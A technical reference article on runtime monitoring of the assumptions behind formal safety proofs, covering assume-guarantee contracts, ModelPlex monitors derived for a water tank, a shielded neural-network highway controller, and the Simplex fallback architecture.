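# Checking at Runtime Whether the Assumptions Behind a Formal Guarantee Still Hold

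## What a formal guarantee assumes and what a runtime check adds

Formal verification proves, by mathematical argument or exhaustive computer search, that a program or controller has a stated property, such as that a robot never drives into a wall. The proof covers every run of a mathematical model, whereas testing covers only the runs that someone tried. The model includes the program and a description of its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. In runtime verification, a field that took its name from a 2001 workshop, a second program reads data from the running system and reports whether a stated condition holds. Engineers can combine the two methods by using a monitor to check the conditions on which the proof depends and switching to a simpler controller when one of them fails.

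### The conditional form

Proofs about systems that interact with the world usually have the form "if A holds, then G holds". G is the guarantee, the property proved about the component. A is the environment assumption, a statement about the world outside the component that is assumed to be true in the proof. Computer scientists write the pair as an assume-guarantee contract (A, G). In the standard definition, which *Pacti* (2023) restates, a component implements the contract if it satisfies G whenever it operates in an environment that meets A.

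Suppose engineers prove that a car with automatic brakes never hits a stationary obstacle in its lane, provided that the brakes deliver a deceleration of at least 8 m/s². A car that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate b stops after v²/2b metres, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 8 m/s². If reaction time is ignored, a controller that brakes fully at that distance therefore stops the car just short of the obstacle. On a wet road the same brakes might deliver only 4 m/s², so the car needs 50 metres to stop. The controller still starts braking at 25 metres, as programmed, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

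The proof is still valid, but nothing follows from it about the wet road. It establishes "if A then G", which is true whenever A is false, whether or not G holds. The car won't necessarily crash, since a driver who happens to brake at 60 metres stops in time on the same road.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, make the role of the assumption exact. They separate an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which concerns a model m and the design-time material x (training data, for instance), from an operational guarantee G, which concerns the real system w in its real environment e. The assumption ranges over all four, and it carries the one guarantee over to the other:

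(m, x satisfy Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x satisfy A) ⇒ (w, e satisfy G)

They also surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing, perception and estimation. They caution that their sample probably over-represents modelling work and that a gap in the papers need not be a gap in deployed systems. A gap in the papers still matters, because an assumption has to be written down before anyone can build a monitor for it.

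### Why deployment leaves the assumption open

Developers usually finish a component before anyone has settled where it will run. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, give this as the basic reason why verification before deployment cannot rule out errors afterwards. During development, developers can prove that the assumption A implies the guarantee G (A ⇒ G), but A describes an environment that does not exist yet.

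Some environments are also hard to model even when they are known. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) considers a controller that relies on a neural network for perception. The standard approach is to prove the controller safe under an assumption about the network's outputs, then prove that the network meets the assumption. The paper describes the second step as infeasible because the network is complex, the sensor is difficult to describe mathematically and the surroundings are random, so it checks the assumption at runtime instead. A better model would not obviously help, because each further model needs its own justification (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019).

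Engineers sometimes choose an assumption because it makes a proof faster to check. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, measured this effect on a cruise-control program. They wanted to show that the car always eventually either registers safe conditions or brakes. Their model checker, a tool that explores every reachable state of a model, explored 949 states in about 20 minutes when the driver could give any combination of inputs. When they assumed that the driver accelerates only if it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, it explored 355 states in under five minutes.

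Then they removed the parts of the program that overrode the driver. The altered program passed under the convenient assumption and failed without it, since a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from ever braking. The researchers made the car crash this way in a simple motorway simulator. They had used the same formal description to build the restricted model and to generate a runtime monitor, which logged the broken assumption at the moment of the unsafe acceleration but did not stop the car. For deployed systems, they suggest that such an alarm should hand control to a human or a failsafe.

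In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) wrote that experience suggested "the primary source of software failure will be violations of assumptions" under which developers had built and certified the software. Developers test flight-critical software so thoroughly against its requirements that the code seldom departs from them, so the remaining risk is that the requirements or the circumstances differ from what people supposed. He attributed such violations to oversights, unanticipated circumstances, and software ageing, in which a program's environment changes while the program stays the same. One of his examples is a Boeing 777 flying near Perth in August 2005, when the unit that supplies motion data to the autopilot restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart algorithm allowed for at most one fault, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions as the autopilot responded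 to essentially random inputs.

Rushby offers a few incidents and no count of failures, so his claim is a forecast from experience. He traces another case, an Airbus fuel emergency, to faulty requirements, which is a related but different problem. His reasoning still seems sound, because the fewer errors verification leaves in the code, the larger the share of failures that must come from outside it.

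### How a monitor reaches a verdict

A runtime monitor is a program that reads measurements of the running system and reports whether a stated condition holds, is violated or is undecided. In ordinary software it reads a sequence of events, such as message arrivals, and in a vehicle it reads a stream of samples, such as speed, brake pressure and distance. With each new item the monitor updates a small internal state and outputs a verdict. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers, according to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026). That paper is about checking the Copilot compiler, because a monitor is also a program and can contain errors.

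Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, defines a monitor's verdicts by what an observer can infer from the measurements so far. The verdict is "true" if every execution compatible with those measurements satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. In one example, a system emits the symbol *p* for a while and then either *r*, after which no error can occur, or *e*, an error. The monitor must output "undecided" until *r* or *e* appears, because both outcomes remain possible.

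The evidence about the braking assumption is more one-sided. One full braking at 5 m/s² refutes the assumption that the brakes always deliver at least 8 m/s², but no number of good brakings proves it, because the next stretch of road may be icy. While the car is cruising, measuring its deceleration provides no evidence either way.

A monitor can raise a false alarm, reporting a violation when the condition holds, or miss a violation, raising no alarm when the condition fails. When measurements are noisy, moving the threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other. Errors also have other sources, as an example from Sokolsky and colleagues shows. They wrote two versions of a program that adds up the distance travelled from a stream of GPS points, where each point is a line with a time, a latitude and a longitude. One version reads number after number and skips line breaks, while the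 other reads a line at a time. Both use the same monitor, which checks that times never decrease and that coordinates lie in their legal ranges.

Suppose that a new sensor adds altitude to every point. The first version reads the altitude as the next time stamp, and the range checks soon set off a stream of alarms. The second version ignores the extra number and stays correct. If the line breaks disappear instead, the first version is unaffected, but the second reads the whole stream as one line, uses only the first point and returns a wrong distance without any alarm. Sokolsky and colleagues could prove before deployment that their monitor never raises a false alarm, meaning an alarm on input that meets the assumption. The proof does not rule out missed violations, where the monitor accepts input that the contract forbids.

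False alarms can also be dangerous if something acts on them. Rushby recounts American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, an Airbus A300 whose display system included a check that treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The plane really did roll that fast while the pilots were recovering from an upset, so the check triggered a reset and the displays went blank.

### What to monitor

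A monitor for the car can check the safety property itself (the car has not touched the obstacle), the component's behaviour (the controller commanded full braking at the prescribed distance) or the environment assumption (the brakes delivered 8 m/s²).

A payment program can refuse a bad transaction before it takes effect, but a car at 20 m/s cannot stop instantly, so a monitor that checks only for a collision raises its alarm too late. After an alarm, control passes to a fallback, a simpler controller proved safe under stated assumptions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives the general condition that the fallback can recover if the actions that led to the alarm have no permanent physical effect, as when the system discards a wrong control decision before it reaches the motors or brakes. A useful physical monitor has to raise the alarm while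 the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe (see the section on the Simplex architecture).

Checking the component catches programming errors, but on the wet road every command the controller issues is correct. Rushby describes a similar case. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The system had selected the healthier of two faulty fuel computers. That computer gave the right commands to the pumps, but one of its faults kept the commands from reaching them. A monitor of the computer's low-level requirements would have found nothing wrong. Rushby suggests monitoring the minimum fuel level in the tanks that feed the engines, a safety property with a built-in margin.

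Checking the assumption can give the earliest warning, but it can also raise alarms that turn out not to matter, such as a warning about weak brakes on an empty road. Rushby would therefore let the response range from a log entry to immediate recovery. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) adds that designers may have to settle for an assumption stronger than the guarantee needs, so that a monitor can check it efficiently. A stronger assumption leads to more harmless violations. Engineers can also derive the monitor from the safety proof, as the water tank example in the next section shows.

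How much an assumption monitor buys depends on distances and times. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, tried one on a simulated service robot that meets an oncoming obstacle. They had proved passive safety, meaning that no collision occurs while the robot itself is moving. The robot brakes when the gap to the obstacle shrinks to

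d = v·t + v_max·t + b

where v is the robot's speed, t its braking time, v_max the assumed top speed of the obstacle and b a buffer that the researchers set by experiment. In their illustration the assumed bound is 0.2. At design time the real bound is 0.15 and the guarantee holds. At runtime the real bound turns out to be 0.25, the monitor detects the excess and the robot brakes to a safe state. If these are metres per second, as in their tests, and braking takes two seconds, the robot has allowed 40 centimetres for the obstacle's approach and the obstacle covers 50.

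Their tests kept the assumed bound on the obstacle's speed at 0.2 m/s and varied the obstacle's actual speed and the radius within which the robot reacts. Collisions still happened when the obstacle was too fast, even with a large radius, and when the radius was too small, even if the obstacle stayed within the speed bound. The monitor widened the range of environments in which the robot stayed safe, but in some environments it correctly raised an alarm and the robot still collided.

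### Four questions

A correct alarm is therefore one of several requirements. The following sections compare cases by asking the same four questions about each. These questions are this reference's own, and no standard prescribes them. Some cases involve no formal proof, so for those the second question is about whatever evidence the engineers had instead.

1. *Can the monitor's measurements reveal the violation?* If a faulty run and a healthy run produce identical measurements, as in one of Bollig's examples, no monitor that receives only those measurements can tell them apart.
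2. *Does the proof cover every environment the monitor accepts?* A monitor that accepts conditions outside A, like the one for the GPS program, raises no alarm in situations about which nobody has proved anything.
3. *Does the alarm come while recovery is possible?* The detection delay, the time between the start of a violation and the alarm, uses up room that the fallback needs, and for some faults it has no upper limit.
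4. *Does the fallback's own safety survive the violation?* Engineers can establish a fallback's safety only over a defined operating envelope, as Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note, and the event that set off the alarm may have pushed the system out of it.

The car on the wet road does badly on all four. Its accelerometer can detect the weak deceleration only once the car brakes. If the engineers set the alarm threshold at 7 m/s² to avoid false alarms, the monitor accepts brakes that deliver 7.5, for which they have no proof. The car first brakes fully 25 metres from the obstacle, so even an instant alarm comes 25 metres too late. A fallback that brakes harder or swerves needs the same grip that the wet road lacks. Slowing to 14 m/s as soon as a rain sensor trips would do better, since the car could then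 stop in 24.5 metres at 4 m/s². But a rain sensor detects water and doesn't measure the grip that the proof depends on.

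## A water tank whose monitor is derived from its safety proof

Engineers can avoid a mismatch like the rain sensor's by computing the monitor from the safety proof. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for doing this with hybrid systems, in which a computer makes decisions at intervals while physical quantities change continuously. The paper explains the method using a water tank whose safety proof takes a few lines.

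### The tank and its proof

The tank holds x litres and must never hold more than m. A controller measures the level, sets an inlet and an outlet valve, and runs again after at most ε seconds. Mitsch and Platzer replace the two valves with one number, the net flow f in litres per second, which is negative when the tank drains. In their model the controller may choose any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

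The lower limit on the flow f is the capacity of the outlet pipe. The upper limit is the free space divided by the longest possible wait, ε seconds, so the tank is just full if that flow lasts the whole wait. Once f is chosen, the level changes at that rate, and the cycle repeats any number of times.

With m = 10 litres, x = 9 and ε = 2 seconds, the highest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second. An inflow of 0.8 could take the level to 10.6 before the controller runs again.

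The safety claim is a formula in differential dynamic logic, a language for reasoning about programs that mix computation with differential equations:

0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [ (control; water)∗ ] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)

The round brackets after the arrow hold one control cycle. The first part, *control*, picks an arbitrary flow and discards it if it is outside the limits. The second, *water*, resets a clock t to zero and lets the level change at rate f for at most ε seconds without falling below zero. The star after the cycle allows any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every run of". So the formula means that if the water level starts between empty and full, it stays in that range, whichever permitted flows the controller picks and however long it runs.

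The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every step of the model, and implies safety. For the tank, the invariant is the safety condition itself, 0 ≤ x ≤ m. If it holds at the start of a cycle and the controller picks a positive flow, the level after t ≤ ε seconds is x + f·t, which is at most x + (m − x) = m. A negative flow only lowers the level. The lower bound doesn't depend on the controller, because the model assumes x ≥ 0 as a fact of physics.

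The proof covers every controller that respects the limits, including a complicated program that nobody has verified. A controller that uses only half the permitted inflow is safe, and so is one that runs more often than every ε seconds, but the proof does not cover one that runs less often.

### Why the safety condition and the invariant are poor monitors

A monitor that checks the safety condition, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, would be the easiest to build, but like the collision check on the car, it raises its alarm too late.

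Monitoring the invariant instead of the safety condition gains nothing for the tank, since the two are identical. In other systems the invariant is stricter, so an alarm on it might come before the accident. But the proof shows that the controller keeps the system safe only from states in which the invariant holds. Once the invariant fails, nothing guarantees that the controller, or a fallback taken from the same model, can still recover.

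A satisfied invariant also gives little information about how the real tank is behaving. Suppose the level is 9.9 litres and the controller has just ordered an inflow of 0.8 litres per second. The invariant holds, but the tank overflows an eighth of a second later. If the inlet valve instead jams open when the tank is half full, the invariant keeps holding until the tank is full, even though the model stopped describing the tank when the valve jammed.

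The monitor therefore has to check whether the model could have done what the tank did. The proof holds for a real system if the system reaches only states that the model can reach. Nobody can prove this in advance, because nobody has a complete description of the real tank, but a monitor can check the current run, one pair of samples at a time.

### From "some run explains these samples" to arithmetic

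At each control cycle the monitor has an earlier level x and a later sample, which consists of the flow f⁺, the level x⁺ and the clock reading t⁺. It has to determine whether some run of the model leads from the earlier state to the later one. In differential dynamic logic, angle brackets mean "after at least one run of", so the condition is

⟨ (one control cycle)∗ ⟩ (f = f⁺ ∧ x = x⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

This formula would be a perfect monitor if a computer could evaluate it quickly, but in practice a computer cannot, because the formula contains a loop, an arbitrary choice and a differential equation. Mitsch and Platzer instead use a theorem prover to try to prove the formula before deployment. The proof cannot be completed, because not every conceivable pair of samples fits the model. When the prover can go no further, some simple conditions on the samples remain unproved, and these become the monitor.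 If a pair of samples satisfies them at runtime, the proof is complete for that pair.

For the tank the derivation goes as follows.

1. The prover replaces "any number of cycles" with "one cycle". If one cycle explains a pair of samples, then some number of cycles does, so this step can make the monitor stricter but never laxer.
2. It turns the arbitrary choice into "there is a flow f", and the test becomes a condition on that flow, −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
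3. It solves the differential equation. At a constant flow f the level after T seconds is x + f·T. The condition now reads "there is a duration T after which the level is x⁺, and throughout that time the level is at least zero and the clock is at most ε".
4. The later sample already contains the flow and the duration, so the prover substitutes f⁺ for f and t⁺ for T, and both "there is" clauses disappear.
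5. "Throughout that time" still refers to infinitely many moments. Since the level changes in a straight line, the prover can replace the clause with a check at the two ends.

The result is a formula that any computer can evaluate:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

An engineer could have written this monitor by hand, and for a tank that might be fine, but Mitsch and Platzer point out that it is easy to make mistakes even here. Because the model sets the clock to zero in every cycle, an engineer might check t⁺ = 0, forgetting that the clock has been running since then. An engineer might also check x ≥ 0 at only one end of the cycle.

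Suppose the tank starts at 9 litres and the controller orders a flow of 0.5 litres per second for 2 seconds. The formula then requires a level of exactly 10 litres. If the sensor reads 9.7, the monitor raises an alarm, although 9.7 satisfies both the safety condition and the invariant. The outlet may be leaking, which doesn't risk an overflow, but the sensor may also be reading low. If the tank really holds 10 litres, the controller will compute a flow limit of (10 − 9.7)/2 = 0.15 litres per second, and a full cycle at that flow will raise the level to 10.3 litres.

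Mitsch and Platzer prove that if a run starts in a permitted state and every consecutive pair of samples passes, the system is safe at every sample. This is about as good an answer as one can get to the second of the four questions, whether the proof covers every environment that the monitor accepts. But the guarantee applies only to the sampled moments. A surge that lifted the level above 10 and subsided within the same two seconds would not appear in the readings.

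The hard computation happens before deployment. The time needed to decide such formulas in general grows doubly exponentially, whereas the time needed to evaluate one on concrete numbers grows only in proportion to its length. Rounding errors remain a risk because computers store most decimals inexactly. The method represents each number as a small interval that contains the true value, so rounding can cause an unnecessary alarm but cannot hide a violation.

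### Three moments at which to check

The formula above is the *model monitor*. It runs at the start of each control cycle and compares the last two samples. It detects any departure from the model, whether the cause is the water, the clock or the controller, but only after the cycle in which the departure happened is over.

The *controller monitor* runs after the controller has chosen a flow and before the command reaches the valves. For the tank, it checks that −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε. When the level is 9 and the controller requests a flow of 0.8, the monitor rejects the command and a fail-safe action, such as draining, replaces it. The model monitor alone would have caught the same command a cycle later, after the water had entered the tank.

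A command that is correct under the model can also cause an overflow, because the real inflow may exceed the ordered one. The *prediction monitor* guards against this by checking that every level the tank could reach before the next cycle satisfies the invariant, given the chosen command and a bound on how far the real flow can stray from the modelled one. If the real inflow may exceed the command f by up to 0.1 litres per second, the level after 2 seconds could be as high as 9 + 2·(f + 0.1), so keeping it at or below 10 requires f ≤ 0.4. The prediction monitor therefore rejects a command of 0.5, which the controller monitor accepts.

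### What the fallback can undo

The general condition for recovery, given in the earlier section, is that the actions that caused the alarm have had no lasting physical effect. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) states this condition as two theorems. In both, a fallback is any controller whose commands the verified model permits.

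Their first theorem covers commands that fail the controller monitor. If the invariant holds when the controller chooses such a command, replacing it with the fallback's command preserves the invariant through the next stretch of physical motion. In the tank, the command for 0.8 is replaced before it reaches the valve.

The second theorem concerns physical deviations. Suppose that, in three consecutive samples, the step from the first to the second fits the model but the step from the second to the third does not. The invariant survives if the fallback acts from the second sample. But the monitor needs the third sample to detect the deviation, and by then it is too late to act from the second. For example, suppose the tank holds 9 litres, the controller orders an inflow of 0.5 litres per second and an unnoticed trickle adds another 0.05. Two seconds later the level is 10.1 litres. A fallback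 starting at 9 litres would have prevented this, as the theorem states, but the first sign of the trickle is the reading of 10.1.

Both theorems also assume that the tank follows the model's differential equation after the fallback takes over. So if the tank keeps deviating from the model, neither theorem shows that the fallback will work.

The prediction monitor mostly solves this problem. With the limit of 0.4, the same trickle leaves the level at 9.9 instead of the expected 9.8. The model monitor raises its alarm while the tank still has room, so the fallback can start draining it. The alarm comes in time if and only if someone has supplied a correct bound on the deviation.

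Without such a bound no method can guarantee safety, because the real system could deviate from the model by any amount and become unsafe between two samples, whatever the controller does. Mitsch and Platzer note that their monitors still detect deviations at the sampling points in this case, but that the fail-safe action is then only best-effort mitigation. With the numbers above, the prediction monitor accepts a command of 0.4 on the assumption that the disturbance is at most 0.1. If the real disturbance is 0.3, the tank reaches 10.4 litres before anything raises an alarm.

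The bound is itself an environment assumption. The method assumes that the tank stays within 0.1 litres per second of the model, rather than that it matches the model exactly. This weaker assumption is much easier to believe and to support with measurements, but engineers still have to establish it outside the proof.

The fallback's safety depends on the same bound, because draining works only if the outlet valve responds. If the outlet is blocked and the inlet has jammed open at 0.5, an order for −1 produces +0.5, a deviation of 1.5 litres per second. The assumed bound of 0.1 rules out this case, but if it happens anyway, the tank overflows even though every monitor correctly reports a problem.

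### Real sensors and valves

The model monitor demands that x⁺ equal x + f⁺·t⁺ exactly, and no real tank would ever pass. Mitsch and Platzer deal with expected errors by building them into the model and proving the safety claim again. Their extended tank has a level sensor that may be off by u litres, a flow that may exceed the command by a factor d, and a clock that may lose up to c seconds per second. The controller's upper limit becomes

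f ≤ (m − xₛ − u)/(d·ε) · (1 − c)

where xₛ is the measured level. With a reading of 9 litres, an error of 0.1 litres, a flow up to 10% too high and a clock up to 5% slow, the limit falls from 0.5 to about 0.39.

This model allows the tank to drain faster than expected, because a leak cannot cause an overflow. A measured level below the prediction therefore no longer triggers an alarm. This removes the false alarm for a leak, but also the useful alarm for a sensor that reads 0.3 litres low. The proof assumes that the sensor never errs by more than u, and the monitor can no longer distinguish a sensor that reads too low from a leak.

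The 2018 paper covers the general case, in which the monitor checks whether a run of the model could connect *some* true values close to the readings, and the controller must choose commands that are safe for *all* true values close to the readings. Mitsch and Platzer tested the resulting monitors in simulations with random disturbances, 100 runs of 50 cycles each. With perfect sensors, the tank's monitor classified every step correctly. With sensor error, 94% of the steps it passed were harmless, and it passed 93% of the harmless steps. The other 6% of passed steps were violations it missed because it accepts anything that measurement error could explain. A slow drift can also go undetected because each step passes the check (see the section on slow drift). The tank's monitor grew from 19 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators for the plain model to 30 with disturbed valves and 100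 with an inaccurate sensor.

### The simulation and the size of the monitors

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a control cycle of 2 seconds. Their controller commanded the same inflow in each of the first three cycles. In the third cycle, at 4 seconds, that inflow was too large for the space left, so the controller monitor rejected it and the fail-safe action drained the tank. Normal operation then resumed. At 12 seconds the researchers added a disturbance of 0.05 to the flow. The controller monitor accepted the command because it was within the limits. At 14 seconds the model monitor detected that the tank's behavior didn't match the model, and the fail-safe action kept the tank from overflowing.

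The paper attributes this last success to the small size of the disturbance, and rightly so, because the two monitors in the simulation were the model monitor and the controller monitor. Nothing reserved a margin in advance. (The paper prints the controller's inflow as 5/2, which would overfill this tank in the first cycle, so the number is probably a misprint.)

They also generated monitors for larger systems that earlier work had verified. KeYmaera X, their newer theorem prover, produced controller monitors with 12 operators for the tank, 78 for an adaptive cruise control, 108 for a ground robot that avoids obstacles and 163 for a system that enforces speed limits. A computer can evaluate formulas of this size in every control cycle. For the speed-limit system, an older version of the tool had produced a controller monitor with 2,452 operators and a model monitor with 19,850, mostly because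 it repeated similar conditions over many branches of the proof.

The evaluation includes only one prediction monitor, the kind that matters most after a physical deviation. It belongs to the tank and has 43 operators. It came from the older tool and needed manual steps, because KeYmaera X could not yet handle the inequalities that describe a disturbed system.

### A neural network on a highway

Nine years later, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, applied the method to a controller that nobody could verify by reading its code. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* uses a published case study in which a neural network drives a simulated car on a highway. The network learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). At each step it scores three actions (brake, keep speed, accelerate), and the car takes the highest-scoring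 one.

The researchers first proved a model safe, much as with the tank. Two cars share a lane, and the car in front may do anything that its engine and brakes allow. The car behind reacts at least every T seconds and can always brake with some guaranteed minimum force. The invariant is that if the front car braked as hard as possible and the car behind braked with that minimum force, the car behind would stop at least a car length short of where the front car stopped.

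Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear car can count on braking at 4 m/s², and the front car might brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car then needs 50 metres to stop and the front car might need only 25, so their positions must differ by more than 25 metres plus a car length. If the rear car can react only once a second and keeps its speed until then, the gap must be another 20 metres longer. The proof holds for any values of these parameters and for a trip of any length.

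The researchers derived a controller monitor from this model and used it in two ways. In one, the monitor replaces an unsafe action with braking. In the other, called a shield, the car takes the highest-scoring action among those that pass the check. They ran 1,000 simulated trips in which the front car performs an emergency stop and the network's car has only its minimum braking force. Every trip began in a state from which the proof guarantees that braking is enough to avoid a crash. The network crashed in 996 trips without a monitor and in none with the monitor or the shield.

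The contrast is so large partly because the test targets a weakness. In training, the car in front rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. Prebet and colleagues trained a second network with frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 such trips without a crash. They then ran a verification tool that searches for every state in which the network's choice violates the monitor's condition. It found 11,059 regions of such states, and simulations started from them produced 8,713 crashes with a braking front car. None of these crashes had occurred in the 1,000 test trips, which is a good reason to keep the monitor on even for a network that tests well.

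The experiment also shows that an environment can fail to fit the model even when it is only a simulator. In the case study's original set-up, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by one step. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "braking" set the target to 15 and the car sped up. A monitor that approved this action as braking would have approved an acceleration. The researchers therefore trained their networks with actions that control the acceleration directly.

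The shield normally includes a model monitor and intervenes only while the surroundings behave as modelled. In early trials, the simulator diverged from the model so often that this condition would have disabled the shield almost everywhere. Prebet and colleagues instead checked only that the current state lies inside the invariant, and they had to loosen even that because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The 2016 paper rejects the invariant check as insufficient for the tank, since a state can satisfy the invariant while the physics departs from the model. The shield's zero crashes are therefore good evidence about the controller's choices but weaker evidence that the proof applied to the simulator.

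The simulator's physics did depart from the model in one way that affected safety. While examining the second network, the researchers found that the car sometimes crashed even though it braked as hard as it could, which is impossible according to the proof. This happened in 181 situations with ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking front car. The simulator computes motion in discrete time steps. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained. Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct and the simulator as faulty throughout. They justify this by the case study's written specification, but add that other projects may not have such a document.

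## The Simplex architecture: switching from a complex controller to a simple proven one

The monitor on the simulated highway overrode a neural network and braked in its place. Control engineers have used a similar arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, since the 1990s. A capable controller that nobody has proved safe runs the system, and a simple proven one takes over before the system becomes unsafe. The architecture's inventors wanted to replace the software of a running factory without stopping the factory.

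### Upgrading software on a running plant

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a company whose research department had found a better way to run a production process. The change was small and had worked in a pilot plant, but the line manager persuaded the company not to make it. The technician who wrote the control program had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had halted the process and cost thousands of dollars.

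Plants that needed high reliability usually ran the same program on several computers and acted on the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, because every copy contains it. Majority voting also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the two old ones outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the upgraded computers outvote the old one and the plant acts on their faulty output.

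The Simplex architecture monitors the state of the plant instead of comparing the old and new controllers' outputs, because two controllers can give different commands and still both meet the requirements. The old controller stands by while a separate program checks whether the plant is still far enough from any state that causes damage or injury. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, presented this design to control engineers as a way to change software safely while the system runs.

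A common demonstration uses an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to a cart. The rod falls over unless the cart keeps moving underneath it. Sha's group at the University of Illinois put a real one online and let people submit their own control programs for it, which is sensible only if something keeps the rod upright when a submitted program is bad.

Sha gave the idea its slogan in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha liked to illustrate it with sorting. A program sorts a list with a fast, elaborate, unverified routine, and a checker tests the output. If the output is wrong, the program sorts the original list again with bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct, so the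 final result is correct whatever the fast routine does.

A sorting program can throw away a bad answer and start again from the original list, but a controller balancing a rod must recover from the rod's current position and motion. Most of the technical work on Simplex is therefore about how late the system can switch to the simple controller and still recover.

### The components and the switching rule

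A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a fallback controller and a decision module. The advanced controller can be anything, even a program with bugs. Engineers prove that the fallback controller keeps the system safe from every state in the recoverable region. They must also verify the decision module, since an error there would invalidate the safety guarantee.

1. The sensors report the current state.
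2. The advanced controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module uses a model of the plant to compute every state that the system could reach by the end of the period if it carried out that command.
4. If all of those states lie in the recoverable region, the command goes to the motors. If any of them lies outside, the fallback's command goes instead.

The safety proof works like the tank's, with the recoverable region as the invariant. If the decision module passes the advanced controller's command, the next state is in the region because the module has just checked that. If the fallback acts, the next state is also in the region because the fallback keeps the plant there. The proof needs no assumptions about the advanced controller, but it does depend on the plant model, both for the module's prediction and for the proof about the fallback.

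The module tests whether the next state is *recoverable*, because a test for safety alone would come too late, as it did for the tank.

### Computing the recoverable region

The classical method uses a Lyapunov function. *Underactuated Robotics*, an online textbook, introduces it as a generalisation of energy, a positive function of the state that decreases as the system evolves. A marble rolling in a bowl with friction keeps losing energy, so it never climbs above its starting height. If engineers can find such a function V for the plant under its fallback controller, the fallback will keep the plant within the states where V ≤ 1 once it is there.

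For linear systems a computer can find V. Write the state as a list of numbers x, which for the pendulum are the cart's position and speed and the rod's angle and rotation rate. In the model, x changes at the rate Ax + Bu, where u is the command and the matrices A and B describe the machine. If the fallback commands u = Kx, then x changes at the rate (A + BK)x. Engineers look for a matrix P that satisfies

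P(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀP = −Q

where P and Q are both positive definite, which means that xᵀPx and xᵀQx are positive for every x other than zero. Then V = xᵀPx falls at the rate xᵀQx, and the set V ≤ 1 is an ellipsoid.

The ellipsoid also has to lie within the system's safety limits. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) uses a pendulum whose rod must stay within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of vertical and rotate at no more than 0.1 radians per second. It writes each limit as aᵀx ≤ 1, where a is a list of numbers. An ellipsoid lies within the limit exactly when aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1, a result Seto and Sha published in 1999. Standard solvers can then search for the largest ellipsoid that passes all these tests.

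Suppose that, for some fallback, V is (angle/0.3)² + (rate/0.1)². A rod at 0.2 radians, rotating at 0.05 radians per second, has V = 0.44 + 0.25 = 0.69, so the fallback can catch it. At 0.24 radians and 0.08 radians per second, V is 1.28. Both readings are within their limits, but the rod is leaning and falling at once, and nobody has proved that the fallback can stop it.

An ellipsoid is a convenient shape, but it usually leaves out some states from which recovery is possible. Wang and colleagues reduce this loss by preparing several fallback controllers, each with its own ellipsoid, and switching to one whose ellipsoid contains the current state. However, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers have no direct method for building a trusted fallback and decision module when the equations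 or the limits are nonlinear.

Another method simulates whole sets of states at once. The computer starts with a small set, works out everywhere the fallback could take the system from there, and repeats until no new states appear. If the resulting set contains no unsafe state, it is a recoverable region. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy system. A quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and in each cycle it either rises by 2 or falls by 1. The fallback orders "down" when x is between 0 and 5 and "up" when x is between −5 and 0. From a start between 0 and 1, x can fall as far as −1 and then rise as far as 2, after which the pattern repeats, so the recoverable region is −1 to 2.

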